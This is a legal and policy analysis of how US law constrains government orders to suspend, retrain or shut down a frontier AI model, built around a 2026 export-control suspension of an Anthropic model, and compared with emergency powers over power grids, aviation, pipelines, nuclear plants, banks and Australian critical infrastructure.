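In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. An appeals court panel ruled for him in 1999. It held that source code is speech when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no duty to justify a refusal promptly in court. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the decision is not binding precedent.

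*Junger v. Daley* (2000) binds courts in four Midwestern and Southern states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. The appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than the ideas it expresses.

Courts uphold a rule aimed at ideas only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few such rules survive. A rule aimed at what software does needs only to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied this easier test to the statute forcing the sale of TikTok. It assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the statute, mainly because China might collect users' data.

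Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but not its weights. The obvious reason for excluding weights is that people cannot read them. A developer could reply that people cannot read a film's digital file either, yet the First Amendment protects the film. The comparison is imperfect because a film file contains one finished work, while a model's weights can be used to generate attack instructions that no one has yet written.

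An export control limited to weights would therefore probably survive a speech challenge. Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues that policy debates after the encryption cases settled that the government can control intangible code, and that what was new in June was applying such controls to a continuously available service. A complete shutdown is more vulnerable because it stops a great deal of lawful writing and research to stop a little hacking. The June letter also set no deadline and gave no criteria for a licence, the same faults that troubled the Bernstein panel.

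### Editorial choice and forced retraining

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be expression, and that a state may not interfere with those choices just to get a balance of opinion it prefers. A developer could argue that it makes similar choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests. Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a company is still expressing itself if it leaves such decisions to an AI system. That doubt applies to a model's individual answers more than to its training, where people decide what the model should refuse.

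If the government ordered a developer to train refusals out of its model, the developer would cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites with a message she rejected. The government would cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court unanimously upheld a law denying federal funding to universities whose law schools excluded military recruiters. The schools had wanted to exclude them because they objected to the military's ban on openly gay service members. The Court reasoned that hosting recruiters was conduct rather than speech, and that students would not mistake the recruiters' views for the school's.

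*FAIR* looks like the closer precedent for military retraining. An army that wants a model to select targets is demanding work rather than expression, and no one would read a classified target list as Anthropic's opinion. The developer's First Amendment claim would be much stronger if officials wanted the model to defend government policy to the public. For weapons work, the objection that Congress never authorised compelled retraining seems more promising than a First Amendment claim.

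### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. Courts decide what process is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake, and the value of extra safeguards against the burden on the government.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the leading application of due process to national security. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used for training. President Obama ordered it to sell them. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should first have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but that it had no right to see classified evidence.

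Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, applied the same rule to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Officials can postpone notice only if they have a "particularized" reason. For example, they can seize a yacht without notice because a warned owner could sail it away. The Pentagon said that a warned company might hide its ties to the Chinese state, but it did not explain how notice would have led Hesai, a publicly traded company that was already on the list, to do so. Garcia also declined to assume that the outcome would have been the same if Hesai had been given a hearing.

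When the June letter arrived, Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. The Center for Data Innovation reported that officials presented their evidence orally. The government would defend this by citing urgency. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the case for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

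A working jailbreak on a public model is closer to the yacht case than to Hesai, because each hour the model stays online gives attackers another chance to use the jailbreak. But the government says officials had already asked Anthropic to repair or withdraw the model, so they probably had time to write a page of reasons. Urgency might excuse withholding reasons on a Friday evening, but hardly for the next two weeks.

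Commerce could also argue that no company has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, as the Supreme Court held in 1904. Anthropic would point to its American contracts and its staff's work in California. Even if Anthropic won, it might get only a hearing. In *Hesai*, the court sent the matter back to the Pentagon, and earlier decisions of this kind had left the designation in force in the meantime.

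### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If officials demand a copy of a model's weights, the government may have to pay under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). In that case, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the Environmental Protection Agency could owe compensation for disclosing or reusing a company's secret data after promising to keep them confidential. A developer that voluntarily submits weights for testing should therefore get a written promise of confidentiality.

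A company ordered to stop an activity is much less likely to be compensated. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines, hoping the miners would move to copper mines and other essential work. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court refused them compensation because the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them. A developer ordered to switch off a model is in much the same position.

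The developer could still argue that the restriction went so far that it amounted to a taking. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), judges consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor and the character of the government's action. Suppose a model earns $400 million a month in profit. An 18-day shutdown would cost its developer about $240 million, but the company would keep the model and could resume sales on the nineteenth day. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

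Claims for more than $10,000 go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but cannot lift the order. That court cannot hear a claim while an earlier suit over the same facts is pending in another court. A developer usually has six years to file, so it can challenge the order first and seek money after that suit ends.

### Obey or refuse

A company that thinks an order is unlawful can ignore it and raise the objection if prosecutors bring charges. With an export-control order, its executives would risk up to 20 years in prison on an untested legal theory. The safer course is to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. According to Rozenshtein, the DPA specialist Charlie Bullock thought in February that Anthropic would most likely do this if it resisted a formal DPA order. Its lawyers should also get the demand in writing, with the statute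 named, because a judge may have nothing to review if the company merely agreed to a request.

Appealing to the agency is unlikely to help in time. A company can appeal many export-control decisions to the under secretary within 45 days, but the decision stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it. In June, a company would have had to ask Jeffrey Kessler to overrule his boss, Howard Lutnick. Commerce's rules for the DPA similarly let a company ask for relief from hardship but require it to keep obeying in the meantime.

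### What Congress has put beyond ordinary review

Companies usually challenge agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets judges set aside decisions that are unlawful, badly reasoned or unsupported by the evidence. These challenges can be effective even in national security cases. On 7 August 2026, a Washington judge blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec after finding that all three of the Pentagon's reasons were factually deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

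A developer cannot challenge an export-control order as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts the Commerce Department's work under the Export Control Reform Act from both the APA's procedures and its provisions on judicial review. The Defense Production Act (DPA) has a narrower exemption, in section 4559. It removes the APA's ordinary rulemaking and hearing requirements but leaves the judicial review provisions in place, so a company can still argue that an agency's DPA order was arbitrary. A company cannot bring that claim against an order the president signs personally, because the president is not an "agency" under the APA.

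| Basis of the claim | Where to sue | What the company can argue |
|---|---|---|
| Order under ECRA | Federal district court | Clear excess of authority; breach of the Constitution |
| Agency order under the DPA | Federal district court | Ordinary APA review; breach of the Constitution |
| Agency order under IEEPA | Federal district court | Ordinary APA review, with deference on security; breach of the Constitution |
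| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | Grounds similar to ordinary APA review; breach of the Constitution |
| Taking of property | Court of Federal Claims | Compensation only |

A statute that limits judicial review does not bar constitutional claims unless Congress clearly says so. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which a CIA employee said the agency had dismissed him for being gay. Lawfare relied on *Webster* to argue that Anthropic could challenge its supply-chain designation despite a statutory limit on review. The court in *Ralls* also heard a due process claim even though the statute shielded the president's decision from review.

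A company can also argue that officials acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their legal powers. FedEx argued this against Commerce after the department claimed it could penalise carriers for unknowingly shipping controlled goods. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit agreed that ECRA did not rule out such a claim but found no violation clear enough for FedEx to win. The Supreme Court has since called this kind of claim a "Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt, and said the agency must have broken a specific prohibition in a statute.

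A developer bringing an *ultra vires* claim has to identify the exact statutory language that officials ignored. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the Northern District of California, Anthropic's *ultra vires* claim against the president's order to stop using its products failed partly because Anthropic had cited procurement statutes only in passing. The strongest basis for such a claim against the June letter might be ECRA's requirement that Commerce identify an emerging technology through an interagency process before controlling it.

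The most important dispute in June was over how dangerous the jailbreak was, and ECRA would have made it hard to bring before a judge. A court reviewing the order under the APA could have asked whether the evidence supported Commerce's position. That question would hardly arise in an *ultra vires* case, though a judge might consider it when deciding whether a shutdown burdened too much speech.

### Who can sue, and how to stop an order quickly

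Anyone who sues must show an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The company named in an order can do this easily, but its customers may have more trouble. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). But Legion is American, and the letter restricted only foreigners. Commerce could have argued that Anthropic caused Legion's loss by choosing to switch the model off for everyone. Legion would have answered that the shutdown was a predictable result of the order, and the Supreme Court has accepted that kind of reasoning in other cases. Legion's employees in Canada would have made its case easier.

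To get a temporary restraining order, a company must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favour it. A restraining order normally lasts up to 14 days and can be extended once. After that, the company needs a preliminary injunction, which has the same test. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), where it let the Navy continue sonar training that environmental groups said harmed whales. The Court was reluctant to second-guess the Navy, and judges would probably be similarly reluctant to second-guess officials about cyberattacks.

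Proving irreparable harm is another obstacle. Courts in Washington usually do not count lost money unless the loss threatens the survival of the business, which may be why Legion called its harm "existential". A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could not easily say that about 18 days without two of its models. It would do better to allege a violation of free speech, which courts generally treat as irreparable harm. Judge Rita Lin treated it that way in Anthropic's San Francisco case, adding that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". Her preliminary injunction had been in force for five months by the time of her final ruling, and the government could not point to any harm from it.

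### Secret evidence

Officials can show classified evidence to the judge privately, without giving it to the company. Some courts expect officials to reduce the disadvantage this creates for the company. In 2012 the federal appeals court in San Francisco faulted the Treasury for using secret evidence against an Islamic charity without considering whether to provide an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. A frontier developer that does classified work may already employ people with clearances, although a clearance alone does not entitle them to see a particular file.

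The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case entirely. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, secrecy prevented the courts from deciding whether the contractors had a valid defence. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had been when the lawsuit began. If a court did the same when a company challenged an order to shut down a model, the model would stay off.

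Much of the evidence about an AI model will be unclassified but dangerous to publish. A judge can handle a working jailbreak much like a trade secret, by sealing the documents and limiting who may read them. Evidence that officials have given only orally is harder to test. Because ECRA displaces the APA, Commerce would not have had to file the usual record of its decision, and the judge might have had to rely on statements that officials wrote after the lawsuit began.

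### Eighteen days against the court calendar

Anthropic's two lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation, both filed on 9 March 2026, show how quickly courts move when they treat a case as urgent. The table applies the intervals from those cases to the June export-control order, assuming Anthropic had sued on Monday 15 June, the first working day after the letter. The intervals come from Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit docket and, for the hearing on 30 July, Lawfare.

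| Event | Time after filing in the March cases | Date if filed on 15 June | Day of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Commerce withdraws the order* | – | *30 June* | *18* |
| San Francisco: preliminary injunction | 17 days | 2 July | 20 |
| D.C. Circuit: ruling on a stay | 30 days | 15 July | 33 |
| D.C. Circuit: oral argument | 71 days | 25 August | 74 |
| San Francisco: hearing before final ruling | 143 days | 5 November | 146 |
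| San Francisco: final ruling | 171 days | 3 December | 174 |
| D.C. Circuit: final ruling | 200 days | 1 January 2027 | 203 |

According to The Next Web (2026), Legion sued on the eleventh day and signalled that it would seek an injunction. That left a week before the order ended. Even the fastest ruling other than a temporary restraining order would have come two days too late. A restraining order could have come sooner, but it would have been provisional and written in a hurry.

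Suing can still be worthwhile, because officials sometimes retreat when they have to defend an order. In August 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi tried to put a federal official in charge of the police in Washington, D.C. The city sued, and Bondi rescinded the order the same day. The city dropped its case after the president's temporary power over the police expired (Bloomberg Law, *DC Drops Suit Challenging Bondi Order in Takeover of Police*, 2025), so no judge decided whether the order had been legal.

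Once an order ends, a court will usually dismiss a request to block it as moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. If that happens during an appeal, the appeals court will often vacate the lower court's ruling. The federal appeals court in New York did this in a case brought by the American Association of University Professors, and its *Judgment* (2026) took effect in July. A developer could therefore win an early ruling against Commerce and later lose the precedent.

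Courts can sometimes hear a challenge even after the government withdraws an order. Officials cannot end a case by stopping the disputed conduct if they remain free to resume it. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) to a man whom the government had removed from its no-fly list after he sued. Courts can also decide disputes over actions that always end too soon to be fully litigated, if the same party is likely to face the same treatment again. An 18-day order is brief enough, and Commerce reserved the right in its letter of 30 June to reimpose the restriction on Anthropic. In *Hesai*, Garcia let the case proceed partly because the Pentagon had not shown that it would stop listing companies without a hearing.

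Anthropic would therefore have had a reasonable chance of getting a ruling after the order ended, and Legion perhaps a smaller one, but only if they kept litigating. Legion dropped its case after getting its model back. Anthropic had just promised to work with the government on future releases, and it was unlikely to recover its lost sales, since the APA does not provide damages and a takings claim would probably fail.

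## How emergency orders work for electricity, aviation, pipelines, nuclear plants and banks

In June 2026, officials had to rely on an export law because Congress had never said who could shut down a dangerous AI model, for how long or at whose expense. Congress has answered those questions for several other industries, though unevenly. The electricity orders of 2025 and 2026 show how far officials can stretch even a power that Congress wrote for a specific industry.

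### An attack on the power grid

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015. It lets the energy secretary order whatever measures seem necessary to protect or restore the grid, without notice or a hearing, once the president has identified a "grid security emergency" in writing. Such an emergency is a cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that seriously threatens or damages the reliability of critical parts of the grid.

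Under the U.S. Code, an order expires within 15 days, and the secretary can renew it only if the president confirms in writing each time that the emergency or the need for the measure continues. If a company can't recover its reasonable costs through the price of electricity, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must create another way for it to do so. A defence site that depends on the protected equipment pays the extra cost. A company that has to break electricity or environmental rules to obey the order is not liable unless it was grossly negligent.

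The company can also challenge the order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018) lets it ask the secretary to reconsider or pause the order, or petition at any time to end it by showing that the emergency is over and the protective work is done. If that fails, it can go to a federal appeals court. Anthropic had nothing comparable in June. But no president appears to have declared a grid security emergency, so nobody knows how well the procedure works in a real one.

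Section 215A might even apply to an AI developer. An order can bind any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, and a data centre that draws power from the high-voltage network is arguably a user. If hackers were attacking the grid with a model running in that data centre, the secretary might order the data centre disconnected. The developer would reply that the law covers it as a consumer of electricity and gives the secretary no authority over its software, but this argument would be weak while the attack was coming from its servers. It would be strong if officials wanted the model off for some other reason.

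### Keeping old power plants open

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act dates from 1935 and is much easier to use. The energy secretary can invoke it during a war, or after finding an emergency caused by a jump in demand, a shortage or "other causes". The secretary can then order companies to generate, deliver or connect power. An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts up to 90 days, but the text on govinfo sets no limit on renewals. If the companies affected cannot agree who pays whom, federal officials can set the terms. A company that breaks environmental law to comply is protected even if a court later cancels the order.

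For most of its history, the power was used in short crises. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events between 2000 and 1 October 2026 that led to orders, 23 of them caused by weather. The shortest order covered four hours on each of two days during a Texas heatwave in 2023. According to Klass and Owen's *The President and the Power Grid* (2026), until 2025 the Energy Department had used the power only when a utility, a state or a grid operator asked it to.

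That changed on 23 May 2025, when the department ordered Consumers Energy to keep its 63-year-old J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan available, eight days before it was due to close. Neither the company nor the regional grid operator had asked for help, and both the operator and the state had approved the closure. Consumers Energy had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices. The department later issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington, Indiana, Colorado and Florida. By March 2026 it had issued more than 40 emergency orders and extensions in under a year, more than in any comparable period in two decades, according to the trade magazine POWER.

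The department argued that the Act "does not require imminence or an unexpected development", as Utility Dive reported. It could also point to its July 2025 forecast that the hours each year in which supply falls short of demand could rise from 8.1 to 817 by 2030 if many plants retired, with data centres accounting for about half of the growth in demand. The department later said that two Indiana coal plants it had kept open were essential during a winter storm in January 2026, according to Utility Dive. The forecast is a serious reason to build or keep power plants, but a poor reason for a temporary order in May 2025, because utilities and states had years to plan for the problem it describes.

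The D.C. Circuit took much the same view on 11 September 2026 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that section 202(c) covers a risk of substantial harm that needs immediate action by the department "in particular", as opposed to the states. According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on the case, the department had shown only the "mere possibility" of a shortfall, without details of its likely severity, timing or location. A court that applied this standard to an AI order would want to know what the model could do, to whom and how soon, none of which was in the June letter to Anthropic.

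The ruling came 476 days after the order and more than a year after it had expired. By then the department was on its sixth order for the plant, as the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel to Challenge 6th Unlawful DOE Order* (2026) noted in August. It issued another on 13 November, which runs until 12 February 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). The department had asked for a rehearing, and an appeals court's judgment does not normally take effect until the court has dealt with such a request, so the department was not openly defying the court. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request, arguing that the ruling restricted the department "at a hard moment for the grid", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reported. Howland's *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (2026)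 reports that the court denied the request.

Nobody has settled who will pay. Klass and Owen, using Consumers Energy's financial filings, put the plant's losses under the orders at $135 million by the end of 2025. Inside Climate News reported that the company's lawyer gave a net cost of $43 million at the court hearing in May 2026, and that the order's opponents estimated much more. Consumers Energy joined the case mainly to protect its right to recover the money from electricity customers. A company that expects someone else to pay has less reason to fight an order, which may be why Michigan and environmental groups led the challenge.

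### Grounding the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an order immediately if its administrator believes an air-safety emergency requires one. The administrator does not have to hold a hearing first, but must start a proceeding on the emergency straight away.

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators followed. On 12 March the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding. On 13 March, after wreckage and refined satellite data suggested that the two flights had behaved alike, the FAA banned American airlines from flying the MAX and everyone from flying it in US territory. The ban had no end date. The FAA lifted it 20 months later, on 18 November 2020, and required new flight-control software and pilot training before each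 aircraft could return to service.

The government did not compensate Boeing, which by January 2020 expected the grounding of the 737 MAX to cost it more than $18 billion, including payments to airlines. By contrast, Congress approved $5 billion for airlines' losses within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the FAA ordered every civilian aircraft in the country to land. The difference makes sense, because the airlines had done nothing to cause the danger.

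The MAX also shows the risk of trusting an expert regulator too much. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees, and a House committee later blamed both the company and the agency. Specialist knowledge did help after the grounding, when the FAA had to decide whether the repair worked.

A company can challenge an FAA order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. An airline or pilot whose certificate the FAA suspends as an emergency has a faster route. The holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days. If Anthropic had had that right on 12 June, it would have received an independent answer about the emergency by 19 June, 11 days before Commerce withdrew the order.

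### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

On 7 May 2021 criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom. The company shut down its pipeline, which carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel, until 12 May. Drivers emptied petrol stations across the Southeast. Before the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines for protecting pipeline computers.

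The TSA can issue a security directive without notice or public comment if it decides that transport security requires immediate action. Within three weeks of the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, it told the operators of the most important pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and appoint someone whom officials could reach at any time. A second directive in July required specific protective measures. Operators, who paid for compliance themselves, complained that some of these measures suited office computers better than pipeline controls. A year later the TSA rewrote the directive to set goals and let companies choose how to meet them.

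A TSA directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it. The board is a check on the TSA, but it isn't independent because all its members work for the president. Congress put a stricter limit on the Transportation Department's separate power to deal with imminent pipeline hazards. If a company challenges an order issued under that power and the department does not rule within 30 days, the order lapses unless the transportation secretary finds in writing that the hazard still exists.

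### Orders to nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can immediately change, suspend or revoke a reactor's licence if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the operator has wilfully broken the rules. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years. The operator bears the cost of such an order.

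A nuclear plant operator can demand a hearing and ask the hearing officers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to suspend the order in the meantime. The hearing officers must check whether NRC officials had adequate evidence for acting immediately or relied on suspicion, unfounded allegations or a mistake. The export-control statute does not entitle an AI company to this check.

The Atomic Energy Act also provides for the government to take over a reactor. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the NRC may enter a licensed plant, recover nuclear material or order the plant to operate, with just compensation for any damage. The president cannot start this process alone. The power is much clearer than any that exists for a model's weights.

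### Taking over a failing bank

Banking is the only industry in which American officials routinely take control of private companies. If a bank is insolvent or in an unsafe condition, the regulator that granted its charter can close it and appoint the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC then immediately acquires the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. It has done this more than 500 times since 2008.

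Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on Thursday 9 March 2023 and asked for another $100 billion on Friday, when California's regulator closed the bank. By Monday the FDIC was running a temporary replacement, known as a bridge bank, with a new chief executive, and depositors had access to all their money. Staff may leave after a takeover, so the FDIC offered employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay. Within three weeks it had agreed to sell most of the business. A bridge bank can last two years and can be extended to five.

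When the FDIC takes over a bank as receiver, shareholders bear losses first, and a fund built from banks' insurance premiums covers remaining losses to insured depositors. The bank's directors are not liable to shareholders for agreeing to the takeover in good faith. Federal law generally bars courts from restraining the FDIC while it acts as receiver, but a bank usually has 30 days to sue to challenge the FDIC's appointment.

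### The regimes compared

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | What officials can order | Time limit | Who pays | Protection from liability | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid attack, section 215A | Attack or solar storm, under way or imminent | President, then energy secretary | Measures to protect or restore the grid | 15 days, renewable | Customers; defence sites for work that serves them | Electricity and environmental rules, except gross negligence | Rehearing, then appeals court |
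| Power shortage, section 202(c) | War, shortage or other emergency | Energy secretary | Generate, deliver or connect power | 90 days if the order may conflict with environmental law, renewable | As the parties agree or officials decide | Environmental law | Rehearing, then appeals court |
| Aviation | Air-safety emergency | FAA administrator | Safety measures, including grounding | None fixed | Airlines and manufacturers | None specific | Appeals court; safety board for certificates |
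| Pipeline security | Need for immediate action to protect transport | TSA administrator | Security measures and incident reports | 90 days unless a board ratifies | Operators | None specific | Board, then appeals court |
| Nuclear plants | Danger to the public, or wilful violation | NRC | Change, suspend or revoke a licence | None fixed | Operators | None specific | Hearing, then appeals court |
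| Failing banks | Insolvency or unsafe condition | Chartering regulator, then FDIC | Closure and transfer of control | Up to five years for a bridge bank | Shareholders and creditors, then the insurance fund | Directors who consent in good faith | Narrow; usually 30 days to sue |
| *AI order, June 2026* | *"Unacceptable risk" of foreign military-intelligence use* | *Commerce secretary* | *Licence for any foreign access* | *None fixed; lasted 18 days* | *Anthropic* | *None specific* | *Clear excess of authority, or breach of the Constitution* |

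Officials who oversee these industries all know before an emergency which companies they may have to direct. Banks have charters, airlines have certificates, and reactors have licences. Grid companies register with the body that sets reliability standards, and the TSA tells pipeline operators if it considers their systems critical. No American law requires an AI developer to have a licence.

A licence also affects compensation. Regulators closed a New York bank, Golden Pacific, in 1985, and its owners claimed that the government had taken their property. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1994, reasoning that investors in such a heavily regulated business should expect that officials might take it over. An AI developer could argue that it had no such warning, though that argument will weaken as more emergency orders follow the one in June.

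The agencies that issue emergency orders also employ people who inspect the industry in normal times. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has some of the expertise of such inspectors but cannot order a developer to take a model out of service.

Aviation and nuclear orders can last indefinitely, and only the electricity laws give companies a clear route to recover their costs. If a developer has to withdraw a model because of its own mistake, the aviation rule, with no clear route to cost recovery, seems fairer. The case for paying the developer would be much stronger if officials made it run a safe model for hospitals during an attack by someone else.

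### Emergency orders that outlast the emergency

By the time the latest order expires, seven Energy Department orders will have kept the Campbell plant under a nominally temporary power for nearly 21 months. Under the 15-day limit in section 215A, the same period would have required about 42 orders, and the president would have had to make a new written determination for each one after the first. A determined president could still have done this, but it would have been harder to renew the orders by habit.

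The pipeline directives have lasted too. The TSA was still renewing them in 2024, when it finally proposed a permanent rule. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered every operating reactor to strengthen its security, and in 2009 it put many of those requirements into its regulations. There is a good argument for keeping both sets of measures, since the threats from hackers and terrorists continued. But companies and the public had no chance to comment on the original measures, and the industry had already paid to comply by the time officials asked for comments.

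Other emergency powers ended on time. Klass and Owen found that the federal government wound down its wartime controls over electricity after both world wars. Orders for hurricanes and heatwaves usually expire within days. One set of orders let two coal units in Virginia exceed pollution limits for 21 months, until 2019, but only as needed while a utility built a transmission line. In each case, everyone could recognise when the need had ended. The Campbell orders rest on a forecast of rising demand, which officials can use to justify renewing them every 90 days for years.

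A time limit would not have stopped Commerce from tying the end of the June AI order to commitments by Anthropic. Congress would also have to limit what officials can demand in exchange for letting an order end.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The FAA can effectively ground an aircraft because each one has a registration number and can only be in one place. A shutdown order can likewise stop a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it cannot stop stolen or published copies.

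Officials would also find it harder to tell when an AI emergency has begun. Bank supervisors can compare a bank's assets with its debts, and engineers can test an aircraft against published standards. Officials had no comparable test for the June jailbreak. A statute could let an expert agency decide, but the agency would still need a test that developers and courts accepted.

Most orders under section 202(c) keep a service running, but the most urgent order to an AI developer would probably stop one. The Congressional Research Service found no recent order that had made a generator reduce its output or shut down. Electricity law is therefore a better model for making a developer supply computing power than for making it withdraw a product. The way electricity law compensates companies would also be harder to apply to AI. Regulators can add a power plant's costs to the bills of customers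 who have few other suppliers, but an AI developer that raised its prices to recover the cost of an order could lose customers to its rivals.

The FAA's order applied to every 737 MAX in American service, but the June letter covered only two models from one company. If Anthropic's tests of rival models were accurate, an attacker could have switched to one of those models. A regulator could in principle have ordered other American developers to block the technique too, but it could not have ordered the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7 to do so.

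## Powers of direction in the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada

The American emergency powers over electricity, aviation and banking each cover one industry. Australia has a single law that lets ministers direct companies in eleven sectors during a serious incident, and the United Kingdom and Canada have drafted similarly broad laws. All three laws rely on powers of direction, under which a minister orders a named company to do, or stop doing, a specified thing. The laws were written with hospitals, power stations and telephone networks in mind, so an official who wanted to direct an AI developer would first have to show that the law covers it.

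### Australia's three steps

In 2021, the Australian parliament added Part 3A to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. Before officials can use it, the home affairs minister must find that an incident has affected, or is likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset such as a major hospital, a port or a payment system. There must be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and no other regulatory system that could deal with the incident effectively. The minister's authorisation lasts up to 20 days, and the minister can issue another if these conditions still hold.

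The department can then take three steps, each harder to justify than the last.

| Step | What it allows | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering direction | Make a company provide information that helps officials decide what to do | Likely to help produce an effective response |
| Action direction | Order a company to do or not do a specified thing | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
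| Intervention request | Have the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the electronic intelligence agency, enter a company's systems to change software, copy or delete data, or disconnect computers | The same, and an action direction would not work; the prime minister and defence minister agree; cyber incidents only |

Before authorising an action direction or an intervention, the minister must show the company a draft and give it 24 hours to respond, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. Anyone who disobeys an action direction risks up to two years in prison. A company that obeys in good faith is not liable for damages, and neither are ASD's staff. The ordinary judicial review statute does not apply to these decisions, but the High Court can still review them under the constitution. The department must report each use to parliament's intelligence committee.

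Microsoft objected to the intervention power while parliament was considering it, arguing that outsiders who enter a company's systems during an attack could add to the confusion. The objection is especially strong for AI, because ASD would struggle to repair a model's safeguards without the developer's staff.

Ministers did not use Part 3A when hackers stole the data of millions of customers from the telecoms company Optus and the insurer Medibank in 2022. Clare O'Neil, then home affairs minister, later called the law "bloody useless" in such an incident, partly because it did not clearly cover the systems that held the customer data. Parliament widened the law in 2024, so information-gathering and action directions now cover incidents of any kind, including physical ones. ASD can still intervene only in cyber incidents.

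### Does Part 3A cover a developer?

The Act's eleven sectors include data storage and processing but not AI. A commercial data centre counts as critical infrastructure if it mainly serves government customers or handles important business data for other critical infrastructure companies. If hackers attacked such a data centre, the minister could direct its owner, whether or not the centre was running an AI model.

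The developer's own position is less certain. It could argue that it sells answers rather than data processing, and that parliament had cloud storage in mind. The government could reply that a model which reads a bank's customer records is processing data in the ordinary sense. The government's reading seems the better one when the developer runs the model on Australian servers for a bank or a hospital, but it seems weaker for a chatbot that people use to plan holidays.

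Even if a developer were within the sector, the minister could not direct it over every danger. A newly discovered jailbreak would not be grounds for a direction until someone used it, or was about to use it, to harm critical infrastructure. Once an attack on a hospital began, the minister could direct the hospital and other companies in the eleven sectors. An action direction to the owner of the servers running the model could plausibly stop the attack.

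### Existing powers in the United Kingdom

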